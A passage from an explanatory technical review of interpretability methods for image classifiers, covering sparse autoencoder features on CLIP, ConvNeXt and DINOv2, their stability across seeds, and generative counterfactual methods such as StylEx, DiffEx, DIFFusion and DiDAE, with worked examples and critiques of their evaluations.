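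| Feature 511 | Images with the feature | Feature 3067 | Images with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western gull | 29 of 30 | Ringed kingfisher | 18 of 30 |
| Heermann gull | 28 of 30 | White-breasted kingfisher | 12 of 30 |
| Mallard | 23 of 30 | Belted kingfisher | 9 of 30 |
| Least tern | 23 of 30 | Scissor-tailed flycatcher | 7 of 30 |
| Ring-billed gull | 21 of 30 | Laysan albatross | 4 of 30 |

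Feature 511 is almost never active for warblers, buntings or hummingbirds, so it separates gulls and similar birds from much of the collection. It is active for more mallards than ring-billed gulls, so "gull" is not quite the right name for it. It also can't identify a species, since it is active in 244 images from the ten species where it is most often active, and only 29 of these (12%) show a western gull.

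Chatzoudis and colleagues describe feature 3067 as an attribute that cuts across bird families. Its responses to the flycatcher and the albatross support this, but four of the five species it responds to most often are kingfishers. It is also absent from 12 of the 30 ringed kingfisher images, so it may depend on the bird's pose or on how much of the throat is visible.

A shared attribute like this can still help identify a species. In the invented example below, one feature is active only for kingfishers, while two others are each active for two kinds of bird.

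| | Kingfisher feature | White throat | Crest | Throat + crest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingfisher | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Gull | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Jay | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Selectivity index | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |

A classifier could use the kingfisher feature, or it could add the throat and crest features and require a total above 3. Both rules are always correct, but someone who inspected only features with a high index would never find the second.

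Features can also correspond to whole groups of classes. Olson and colleagues trained autoencoders on every layer of DINOv2 and compared the classes that activate each feature with the WordNet hierarchy. In layer 36 of 40, the autoencoder had 90 features, under 1% of its 12,288, that were active for every ImageNet class in some larger group, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. None of DINOv2's original channels came close to covering a group in this way.

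A feature's response to a class does not show that the classifier uses the feature. When Chatzoudis and colleagues removed the strongest features of each image together, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 62.7% to 1.7%, close to the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes. The features therefore matter jointly, but the test did not measure the effect of any single one.

Their main experiment strengthened the active features instead, which raised CLIP's accuracy on three datasets by 0.9 to 4.1 percentage points. When they used the true labels of similar images to choose which features to strengthen, accuracy rose by up to 21.4 points. They conclude that the features most useful for reconstruction need not be the most useful for classification. This is plausible, but much of the gain probably comes from the labels, since applying them directly to CLIP's activations, without an autoencoder,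 raised accuracy by up to 23.7 points.

### Aircraft parts under blur and suppression

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) tested individual features learned from ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that classified aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last feature layer has 768 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, so each image gives 49 lists of 768 activations. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct each list from a dictionary of 8,192 features, and the reconstructions preserved 99.8% of the variance.

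For every feature, Sharma collected the 50 test patches that activated it most. From the 100 features with the strongest grids, he chose eight that were easy to interpret and varied in appearance. He then made two kinds of edit to the images in each grid:

- **Blurring** the patch itself, or the patch and its neighbours (a 3 × 3 block), with a random patch or block of the same image as a control.
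- **Suppressing** the feature inside the network, either at its strongest position or at all 49, with a random feature as a control.

He measured the drop in the class score and in the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest rival score:

$$m(x)=f_y(x)-\max_{c\neq y}f_c(x)$$

The table shows the averages over the eight features. Sharma compared the suppressed versions with an unedited reconstruction so that reconstruction errors don't count as effects of the feature.

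| Edit | Drop in class score | Drop in margin | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch | 0.478 | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3 × 3 block | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random block | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the feature at one position | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0% |
| Suppress the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |
| Suppress a random feature everywhere | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0% |

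The blurred regions affect the class score and discriminate between classes. Blurring the whole block around the patch reduced the margin by more than it reduced the class score, so the score of the highest-scoring other class rose slightly.

The random blocks are a fairly weak control because some cover sky or runway, and those at the edge of the image are smaller. Blurring an equally detailed part of the same aircraft would be a stricter comparison. Blurring a patch also removes everything in it, so the result is evidence that the region matters, but not that the feature used to find it does.

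Suppressing a feature tests the feature itself, and the effects were tiny. The results for single features also show that how a grid looks reveals little about them.

| Feature, with Sharma's description | Most common family in the grid | Label changed by blurring the block | Drop in margin after suppression everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1420: flap track fairings (housings under the wing) | A330, 36% | 54% | 0.000 |
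| 1589: cockpit of old warplanes | DHC-1, 78% | 38% | 0.033 |
| 2545: rear landing gear | Boeing 737, 100% | 4% | 0.114 |
| 2817: landing gear strut and nearby parts | Dash 8, 100% | 24% | 0.160 |
| 3807: windows of business jets | Gulfstream, 90% | 16% | 0.043 |
| 3822: struts between biplane wings | DH-82, 98% | 6% | 0.186 |
| 3892: area around wing and engine | Boeing 747, 100% | 22% | 0.352 |
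| 6392: windows of airliners | Boeing 737, 78% | 12% | 0.016 |

Blurring around the flap track fairings changed the label in more than half of the images, but suppressing that feature did not change the class's margin over its strongest rival. Suppressing the airliner windows lowered the class score by 0.074 but the margin by only 0.016, so the rival's score fell almost as much, as expected given that other airliners also have windows. The four features with the most uniform grids had the largest effects on the margin. This is only weak evidence that selective features matter more to the decision, because the sample was eight features chosen by hand.

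The features also probably cover more of the image than their grids, which show one patch at a time. ConvNeXt averages the 49 positions straight after this layer, so the effects of small edits at different positions roughly add up. Suppressing the Boeing 747 feature everywhere lowered the class score about 24 times as much as suppressing it at its strongest position, so the feature must have been active across roughly half of the image or more.

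Another problem is that the 50 patches are not independent. The test set has about 1,000 images, or 14 per family on average, so a grid filled by one family may show the same aircraft several times.

Sharma concludes that the classifier spreads its evidence over many features and positions. Several features might also be interchangeable, as kernels can be. As a next step, he proposes suppressing related features together, which would help to measure this. He acknowledges that the study covers one network, one dataset, one layer and one autoencoder, that he named the features by eye, and that the eight features may not be representative of the dictionary. None of them responded to only one part. The landing gear features, for example, sometimes responded to engines. Blurring may also disturb the network in ways unrelated to the missing part.

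### Building the classes into the dictionary

Sharma had to work out which family went with each feature after training. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) learns this link during training, in a table $M$ with a row for every feature and a column for every class. An entry near 1 assigns the class to the feature, and an entry near 0 doesn't. The method limits the average to 40 classes per feature, but training can divide them unevenly, so one feature can have a single class and another a hundred.

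For an image $x$ with $\hat k$ active features, the score of class $c$ is the share of these features that claim it:

$$s_c(x)=\frac{1}{\hat k}\sum_i p_i(x)\,M_{ic}$$

Here $p_i(x)$ is close to 1 if feature $i$ is among the active ones and close to 0 otherwise. It ignores how strongly the feature is active, so one very strong feature can't decide the score. If $y$ is the true class, training minimises

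$$L=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\gamma L_{\text{aux}}+\mu\Big(-\frac{s_y}{\tau}+\log\sum_c e^{s_c/\tau}\Big),$$

where $L_{\text{aux}}$ revives unused features, $\mu$ is 0.2 and $\tau$ is 1. The bracket is small when many active features claim the true class and few claim the others. Suppose there are only two classes and an image of a robin has four active features, three claimed by "robin" and one by "goldfinch". The scores are 0.75 and 0.25, and the bracket is 0.47. If all four belonged to "robin" alone, it would be 0.31.

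Training can lower the bracket by changing the table to match the active features, which only describes the dictionary. Stępień and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the objective with a fixed encoder, the best table just records which features are active unusually often in each class. Training can also lower the bracket by changing the encoder so that different features become active, which reshapes the dictionary to fit the labels.

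They tested the method on CLIP's activations for ImageNet. In the table, "agreement" measures how closely the links between features and classes from the training images match links calculated separately from new images, where 1 is a perfect match. Accuracy is calculated by predicting the class with the highest $s_c$. The last two columns measure whether removing 20 or 600 of a class's features harms recognition of that class more than of others. Higher values are better in every column.

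| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Agreement | Accuracy | Removing 20 | Removing 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, no labels | 97.3% | 0.410 | 0.2% | 0.450 | 0.051 |
| Standard, no labels | 89.9% | 0.555 | 76.0% | 0.428 | 0.432 |
| ClasSAE, shuffled labels | 97.7% | 0.017 | 0.1% | 0.453 | 0.052 |
| ClasSAE | 93.4% | 0.822 | 75.0% | 0.082 | 0.513 |
| ClasSAE Hard | 91.0% | 0.847 | 78.9% | 0.064 | 0.517 |
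| ClasSAE L¹ | 86.4% | 0.851 | 79.9% | 0.011 | 0.474 |

BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a batch of images rather than in each image. ClasSAE Hard combines this limit with the class objective, and is the version Stępień and colleagues recommend.

Much of the class structure was there before this training. The standard autoencoder was trained without labels and still reached 76.0% once the researchers had counted which features went with which class. Olson and colleagues likewise reached 79.7% with a simple linear classifier on CLIP's activations, though perhaps with a different version of CLIP. The test with shuffled labels also shows that this training can't create a link between features and classes that holds for new images if there was none to begin with.

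But the labels change how the dictionary divides up this information. Removing 20 features of a class has a clear, specific effect in the dictionaries trained without labels, but very little effect in ClasSAE's. The researchers explain that ClasSAE needs more features to represent a class, and its advantage appears when they remove hundreds. This is a disadvantage for a person who can look at perhaps 20 grids per class. ClasSAE's reconstruction is also worse than BatchTopK's.

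The information about classes comes from the network, but the features are sorted by class because the autoencoder was trained to sort them that way. Training with labels for the background, such as grass or water, might sort the features just as cleanly, and would show whether CLIP's activations represent classes differently from other properties of an image. As with PICNN's clusters, a feature that responds to a photographer's tag could also be assigned to the class of the bird in the photo.

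In a smaller, more encouraging experiment, Stępień and colleagues trained ClasSAE on patches from DINOv3, giving every patch the label of its whole image. In a picture of a Siamese cat and a terrier, the features associated with each class were active on the corresponding animal. The features were therefore more localised than the labels used to train them, at least in the one picture shown.

### A different seed, a different dictionary

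An autoencoder starts training from random numbers set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and obtained substantially different dictionaries of features. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than those trained with the standard penalty.

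*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that groups of features are more consistent across training seeds than single features are. For example, two features might have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with one seed, and (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) with another. The directions differ, but both pairs span the same plane. The individual features that do recur carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction.

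Training methods can increase the overlap between dictionaries learned in separate runs. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports clearly more similar dictionaries for both standard and TopK autoencoders. However, similar dictionaries at the end of training do not always show that the runs converged. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examined a method known for its stability and found that both runs had started from the same dictionary.

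Even a feature that recurs may not do the same thing. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five autoencoders per setting on layers of DINOv2 and SigLIP, another model trained on images and text. He paired features from different seeds by direction, removed each one separately, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$:

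$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, a limit Li chose. If the second change points the same way as the first but is half as large, the pair barely passes.

| Layer and dictionary size | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other seeds |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 layer 6, 6,144 features | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 50 of 640 (8%) |
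| SigLIP layer 11, 6,144 features | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 211 of 640 (33%) |
| DINOv2 layer 11, 3,072 features | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 368 of 640 (58%) |

When Li matched the features to autoencoders with random directions, no pair passed, so the successes are not due to chance. Nor was a close match in direction enough. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 closest matches failed. One reason is that two features can point the same way but be active on different parts of the image. The error at the layer where Li removed the features is

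$$1+r^2-2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the directions, $r$ is the ratio of the features' overall strengths, and $\rho$ measures how well their activity matches from patch to patch. Suppose both features have exactly the same direction and are equally active on 100 patches each, but share only 80 of them. Then $c$ and $r$ are 1, $\rho$ is 0.8 and the error is 0.4, well over the limit. Their grids could also look quite different.

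Conversely, two grids can deserve the same name even when removing the features has different effects. Li named features after the objects they covered in labelled photographs, although more than nine in ten got no name. In two of the settings, 30 pairs in which both features had names failed the test, and the names agreed in 29 of them. Neither model assigns images to fixed classes, so the study doesn't show how often a feature's effect on a class score would carry over.

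A single grid is still informative because, whatever the seed, its images did activate that combination of channels in the original network. The grid for feature 511 shows that CLIP represents many gulls similarly, but not that CLIP has a separate gull feature or that another dictionary would contain one. Conclusions about missing features are even less secure, since one dictionary might lack a feature for white throats that another contains.

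The experiment on Sharma's Boeing 747 feature would be worth repeating with four more autoencoders trained from different seeds. This would show whether a similar grid appears each time and whether suppressing the matching feature lowers the margin by a similar amount.

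## Generated images that change one class into another

A grid of patches works well for features that occupy one part of the picture, such as landing gear or a white throat, but badly for a yellow cast over a whole leaf, the apparent age of a face, or the size of a cat's eyes relative to its head. In *Explaining in Style* (2021), Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues point out that heatmaps have the same limitation. Even a well-placed heatmap shows which region matters but not how it would have to change to alter the classification.

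An image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers called a code into a picture, can display class-discriminative features. If changing one number enlarges the eyes and changes nothing else, the pictures before and after the change show the feature. Running the classifier on both measures the feature's effect on the class score. If the classifier's label changes, the edited picture is a counterfactual image.

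Most methods search for a separate counterfactual for each image. Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, describe the usual search as minimising

$$f(\tilde x)+\lambda\, s(x,\tilde x),$$

where $f$ is the score of the original class, $s$ measures how different the edited picture $\tilde x$ looks from the original $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. For example, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, turn an "Egyptian cat" into a "Persian cat" by giving it longer, fluffier fur. The search for the next Egyptian cat might change something else.

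Group visualisation needs an edit that works on many images. If $z$ is the code of an image and $G$ the generator, an edit direction $d$ gives

$$\tilde x=G(z+\alpha d),$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. The direction is the same for every image, so the average change in the class score describes the whole collection.

### StylEx

*Explaining in Style* presents StylEx, a method that uses an image generator called StyleGAN2. The generator is trained against a second network, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. StyleGAN2 has many "style coordinates", many of which control a single visible property each.

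An ordinary generator has no reason to draw details that matter only to the classifier, so StylEx includes the classifier in the training. An encoder $E$ turns a picture $x$ into a code, and the generator redraws the picture from this code and the classifier's output, $x'=G(E(x),C(x))$. Training minimises

$$L=L_{\text{adv}}+L_{\text{reg}}+L_{\text{rec}}+D_{KL}\big(C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big).$$

The first three terms reward realistic images, smooth changes and accurate copies. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which FACE also uses to preserve the prediction. A copy of a diseased retina that omits a tiny lesion may look almost perfect, but this term penalises it if the classifier now labels it healthy.

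A procedure called AttFind then ranks the coordinates. The table shows an invented case with four pictures that a classifier labels "dog". Each number is the rise in the "cat" score after one edit.

| Picture | Pointed ears | Narrow pupils | Closed mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

AttFind picks pointed ears, which have the highest average. It then sets aside the pictures whose score rose by more than a threshold, here 2, because pointed ears already explain them. For the remaining pictures, C and D, the averages are 1, 0 and 2.75, so it picks the closed mouth. No pictures are left, so the search stops. In practice, AttFind tries each coordinate in both directions and rejects any that raises the average score both ways.

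Ranking by the overall average would have put narrow pupils second, although they help with the same pictures as pointed ears. AttFind instead looks for an edit that works on the pictures where the first one fails, which is useful when the classifier recognises a class in several ways. However, narrow pupils then never appear in the display, even though they raise the score by 3 points in half of the pictures. The classifier may therefore use features that are missing from the list.

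To display a coordinate, the researchers apply the same edit to pictures from both classes and print the classifier's output on each. For a classifier of perceived age, one coordinate adds or removes glasses. StylEx is meant to show what the classifier has learned, including biases such as a link between glasses and age.

Two user studies tested whether people could recognise the edits. In one, participants saw two animations of the same edit and then had to choose which of two further animations also showed it. They were right 96.0% of the time for perceived gender, 98.3% for perceived age, 91.6% for diseased leaves and 93.3% for cats and dogs. When the coordinates were chosen by an older method, which compares their values between the classes, participants were right 78.3%, 85.0%, 91.0% and 65.0% of the time, respectively.

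In the other study, people described each edit in up to four words. For all but one of the StylEx coordinates, every description shared a word, such as "glasses". The same was true of fewer than half of the older method's coordinates. Both studies show that people can recognise the edits. Unlike the test of CRAFT with huskies and wolves, they don't show that people can predict the classifier's answers.

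The researchers also counted how many of 1,000 images changed class after up to ten edits in combination.

| Classifier | StylEx | AttFind, ordinary generator | Older selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy or diseased retina | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
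| Cat or dog | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

Including the classifier in the training made almost no difference for faces, but it was essential for retinas, because a generator trained without it produced only healthy ones. Cats and dogs look so different that changing the class of 94% of the images took 40 edits.

The 100% result for retinas may be too high, because the classifier used to evaluate the edits was also used to train the generator. The generator could have learned to exploit that classifier's quirks. Evaluating the edits with a classifier not used in training would be a stricter test.

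In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and outer eye. They ranked coordinates by the share of images in which an edit changed the prediction by more than 0.15. With this ranking and a threshold of 2, all three edits in the invented example would tie at 50%, and narrow pupils would stay in the display.

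A panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers then interpreted the edits. Some matched known signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart. Others were spurious: underexposure made the classifier more likely to call an X-ray abnormal, and eye make-up made it more likely to predict low haemoglobin. Underexposure affects the whole picture, so patches would probably not have shown it. The researchers describe these findings as hypotheses and say that the method isn't designed to infer causes. Finding out why make-up goes with low haemoglobin requires a study of the patients.

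### One direction for a whole dataset

StylEx needs a new generator for every classifier. Sobieski and Biecek avoid this with a diffusion autoencoder. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image remains. In the autoencoder, a code, typically of 512 numbers, guides this process and holds most of the recognisable content, while a separate noise map holds details such as individual strands of hair.

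The method takes a single source image, makes many small random changes to its code, and generates an image from each changed code. It then trains a small network that uses the code to predict the classifier's score and the visible difference. The gradient of this network gives the direction for the edit, so the method doesn't need access to the classifier's internals.

On the face dataset CelebA-HQ, one direction changed an age classifier's label for 96.0% of images, and another changed a smile classifier's label for 97.5%. For five findings in chest X-rays, the rates ranged from 74.7% to 91.4%. The choice of source image hardly mattered, since directions from five faces changed the age label in 96.4% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

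Despite these high rates, the same direction can change different features in different images. One direction for age altered a woman's skin and mouth but mainly the upper lip of two men, perhaps because many older men in the photographs have moustaches. Someone who saw only the men might conclude that the classifier judges age by the upper lip. Directions from different source images also changed different features. A direction that works on nearly every image can therefore combine several decision strategies. The strength $\alpha$ also varies, because the method searches for the best value for each image.

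### Edits with names

Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, start with a list of attributes instead of searching the code. Their method, DiffEx, gives the vision-language model GPT-4 a few example images and asks for a hierarchy of features. For faces, "mouth features" includes "beard", which in turn includes "goatee" and "Balbo beard". An editing program based on a text-to-image diffusion model applies each attribute to $N$ images, and DiffEx calculates the average class score:

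$$f(s)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}C\big(g(x_i,s)\big),$$

where $g(x_i,s)$ is image $x_i$ with attribute $s$ added.

Trying every combination would take too long, so DiffEx uses a beam search. It scores the broad groups, keeps the best few, and tries the attributes inside them. It keeps an attribute only if the attribute scores higher than its group. This search can miss a high-scoring attribute in a low-scoring group. For example, if the search keeps only one group, and "mouth features" scores 0.6 and "accessories" 0.5, it never tries "glasses", even if that attribute would score 0.9.

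Edits to eyebrows (0.74), make-up (0.50) and moustaches (0.47) had the largest average effects on perceived age, while beards came eighth (0.15). Adding a collar made an animal more likely to be classified as a dog. Some attributes mattered mostly in combination. A hairband or a new lip colour alone barely changed a face's age score, but together they shifted the score strongly towards young. Kernels can interact in the same way, and a ranking of single edits would not show this.

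DiffEx can also edit whole scenes, whereas StylEx worked on single subjects, such as a face or a leaf. For example, adding a tractor or a dirt road to a scene raised a classifier's score for "rural".

In one study, 35 participants chose which of four attributes best explained an edited picture of a bird. They were right 53% of the time with Grad-CAM, 76.5% with StylEx and 88.4% with DiffEx. This comparison is unfair because participants in the DiffEx condition saw the attribute's name next to the picture, so the result reflects the value of a caption more than the quality of the edit.

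### Teaching people the difference

The methods so far explain a classifier to people who already know the classes. Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, use edits to teach people classes they can't yet tell apart. Their method, DIFFusion, encodes the images of both classes with CLIP and moves the code of a picture by the difference between the class averages:

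$$\hat c=c+\omega\,(\bar c_{\text{target}}-\bar c_{\text{source}}),$$

where $\omega$ sets the strength. A diffusion model redraws the picture from the new code, while noise maps recovered from the original preserve its other details. About 50 images per class are enough for most datasets.

The researchers trained three classifiers with different designs, separately from the editing method, and used their average to judge the edits. For each image, they tried ten edit strengths, from weakest to strongest, and kept the first edit that changed the label. This succeeded for at least 98% of images on all six datasets.

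The teaching experiment used two pairs of classes. One pair was monarch and viceroy butterflies, which look very similar. The other came from simulations of gas around a black hole, in which the magnetic field either holds back the inflow (MAD) or doesn't (SANE). For each pair, three groups of ten students studied for three minutes and then labelled 50 new images, half from each class. One group saw only labelled pictures. The other two also saw videos of a picture gradually changing class, made with DIFFusion for one group and with the best rival method for the other.

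| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pictures | 78.6% | 61.6% |
| Pictures and rival's videos | 77.2% | 62.8% |
| Pictures and DIFFusion videos | 90.8% | 87.8% |

Guessing would give 50%. The group with the rival's videos is a good control because it shows that watching a picture change class isn't enough by itself. Each group had only ten people, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the differences between DIFFusion and the labelled pictures were statistically significant (*p* = 0.016 for black holes and 0.004 for butterflies).

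For the black holes, the edits drew attention to the ring's brightness and the evenness of the wisps around it, which experts had not previously identified as distinguishing features. This is the best evidence that generated contrasts can show people something new. But the participants learned to recognise the true classes, so their success doesn't show that any particular classifier uses the ring or the wisps.

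### Many edits at low cost

Visualising a class may require making the same edit to hundreds of images, so speed matters. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) presents a fast method, DiDAE, which encodes each image with an existing model such as CLIP, moves the code along one direction from a dictionary, and redraws the image with a diffusion model. The directions come either from a singular value decomposition of the codes or from a rotation that aligns the codes with known attributes.

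One kind of edit simply reverses the sign of a component and needs no classifier. Another uses a linear classifier with score $w^{\top}z$. (For other classifiers, Bender and Morik first fit a linear approximation.) To change the class along direction $v$, they calculate

$$z'=z-\frac{2\,w^{\top}z}{w^{\top}v}\,v,$$

which turns a score of 5 into −5. If $z=(3,1)$ and $w=(1,2)$, moving along the second coordinate gives (3, −4), while moving along the first gives (−7, 1). Both new codes have a score of −5, but the first coordinate had to move twice as far because the classifier gives it half the weight. The formula produces a change of class for any direction with the slightest effect on the score, so the length of the move is a better guide to a feature's importance than the change of class.

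Bender and Morik count an edit as successful only if it also changes the prediction of a second network, which they train from scratch to imitate the classifier. This guards against edits that work only because of one network's quirks. They tested DiDAE on squares and blond-hair photographs like those used to test SpRAy.

| Classifier | DiDAE: successful edits | DiDAE: images per second | Best rival: successful edits | Best rival: images per second |
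|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, ResNet-18 | 17.5% | 64 | 36.0% (SCE) | 0.02 |
| Squares, linear | 22.5% | 64 | 6.0% (DiME) | 0.02 |
| Blond, ResNet-18 | 42.0% | 12 | 92.0% (SCE) | 0.02 |
| Blond, linear | 49.0% | 12 | 11.5% (FastDiME) | 1.25 |

On the ResNets, SCE's success rates are more than twice as high as DiDAE's, though Bender and Morik describe SCE as "slightly" better. DiDAE is much faster, producing about five successful edits per second on the blond-hair ResNet, while SCE takes almost a minute to produce one. SCE also can't explain the linear classifiers, which use the codes of an existing model directly.

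Bender and Morik also added edited images to the training data, keeping the original label when the edit had changed only a spurious feature. The ResNet's average accuracy over the four groups rose from 51.1% to 91.9% on the squares, but only from 74.3% to 78.3% on blond hair, where the spurious feature was gender.

### Checks on the generator

In one of Sobieski and Biecek's edits, removing a smile also slightly changes the hair clip, eyes and nose. Viewers can't tell which of these changes affected the classifier's output. Luu and colleagues warn that such extra changes can mislead people about what the classifier relies on. Raters gave DiffEx's edits about 3.2 out of 5 for changing only the intended attribute, which suggests the problem is common.

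To filter out irrelevant changes, Sobieski and Biecek divide the edit into small steps and give each pixel an attribution:

$$A_i=\frac{x_i-x_i'}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\frac{f(\tilde x^{k+1})-f(\tilde x^{k})}{\tilde x_i^{k+1}-\tilde x_i^{k}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are the values of pixel $i$ before and after the edit, and the $m$ pictures $\tilde x^k$ form a sequence from one version to the other. In the paper's example, the map highlights the teeth and the tip of the nose and barely shows the other changes.

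I doubt the formula can do this reliably, because all the pixels change at once and it credits each one with the whole change in the score. Suppose the score rises by 3 in each of two steps, while a tooth pixel brightens by 20 per step and a hair-clip pixel by 5. The formula gives the tooth pixel (40/2) × (3/20 + 3/20) = 6 and the clip pixel (10/2) × (3/5 + 3/5) = 6, even if the classifier ignores hair clips. It can separate the two only if they change at different points in the sequence. Restoring the original hair clip and running the classifier again would be a simpler and better check.

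Luu and colleagues prevent unwanted changes by allowing edits only in the region that a heatmap marks as important for the original class. This protects the background but depends on the heatmap being right. The restriction also rules out features such as underexposure, which a generator is particularly good at displaying.

The generator may also be unable to draw the feature that the classifier uses. To test for this, the StylEx researchers trained a generator without the classifier and found that it drew only healthy retinas. Like LAD, DiffEx can miss unexpected features, since it can test only attributes that GPT-4 proposes. Bender and Morik acknowledge that DiDAE's redrawing can smooth away fine detail.

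A basic check is to redraw an image without any edit and see whether the class score changes. Chiquier and colleagues did this by setting the edit strength to zero, and the classifiers' probabilities stayed roughly the same. But a generator could pass this check and still fail to reveal a shortcut. For example, it might copy a photographer's tag perfectly but have no direction that removes it.

An edit can also show the difference between two sets of photographs instead of the classifier's rule. DIFFusion is especially prone to this because it calculates its direction without using a classifier. Suppose a code has only two numbers, one for a plant's shape and one for the dryness of its surroundings. If squirreltail grass averages (1, 5) and Canada wild rye averages (2, 1), the direction from the first to the second is (1, −4), and the surroundings change four times as much as the plant.

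Chiquier and colleagues found this effect with real photographs of the two grasses, where the edits changed the background more than the plant. When they tried dachshunds photographed in the jungle and corgis photographed in the desert, the edits mostly changed the dogs, perhaps because the dogs stood out more clearly from the background. They present this sensitivity as both a limitation and a way to reveal bias in a dataset.

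StylEx is less prone to this problem because it selects edits by their effect on the classifier. The second network in Bender and Morik's test doesn't address the problem, because it imitates the classifier and would react to the same background. A more informative test would compare two classifiers that rely on different features, such as networks P and Q from the bird example. A method that explains the classifier should highlight the tag for P but not for Q, whereas DIFFusion would produce the same direction for both.
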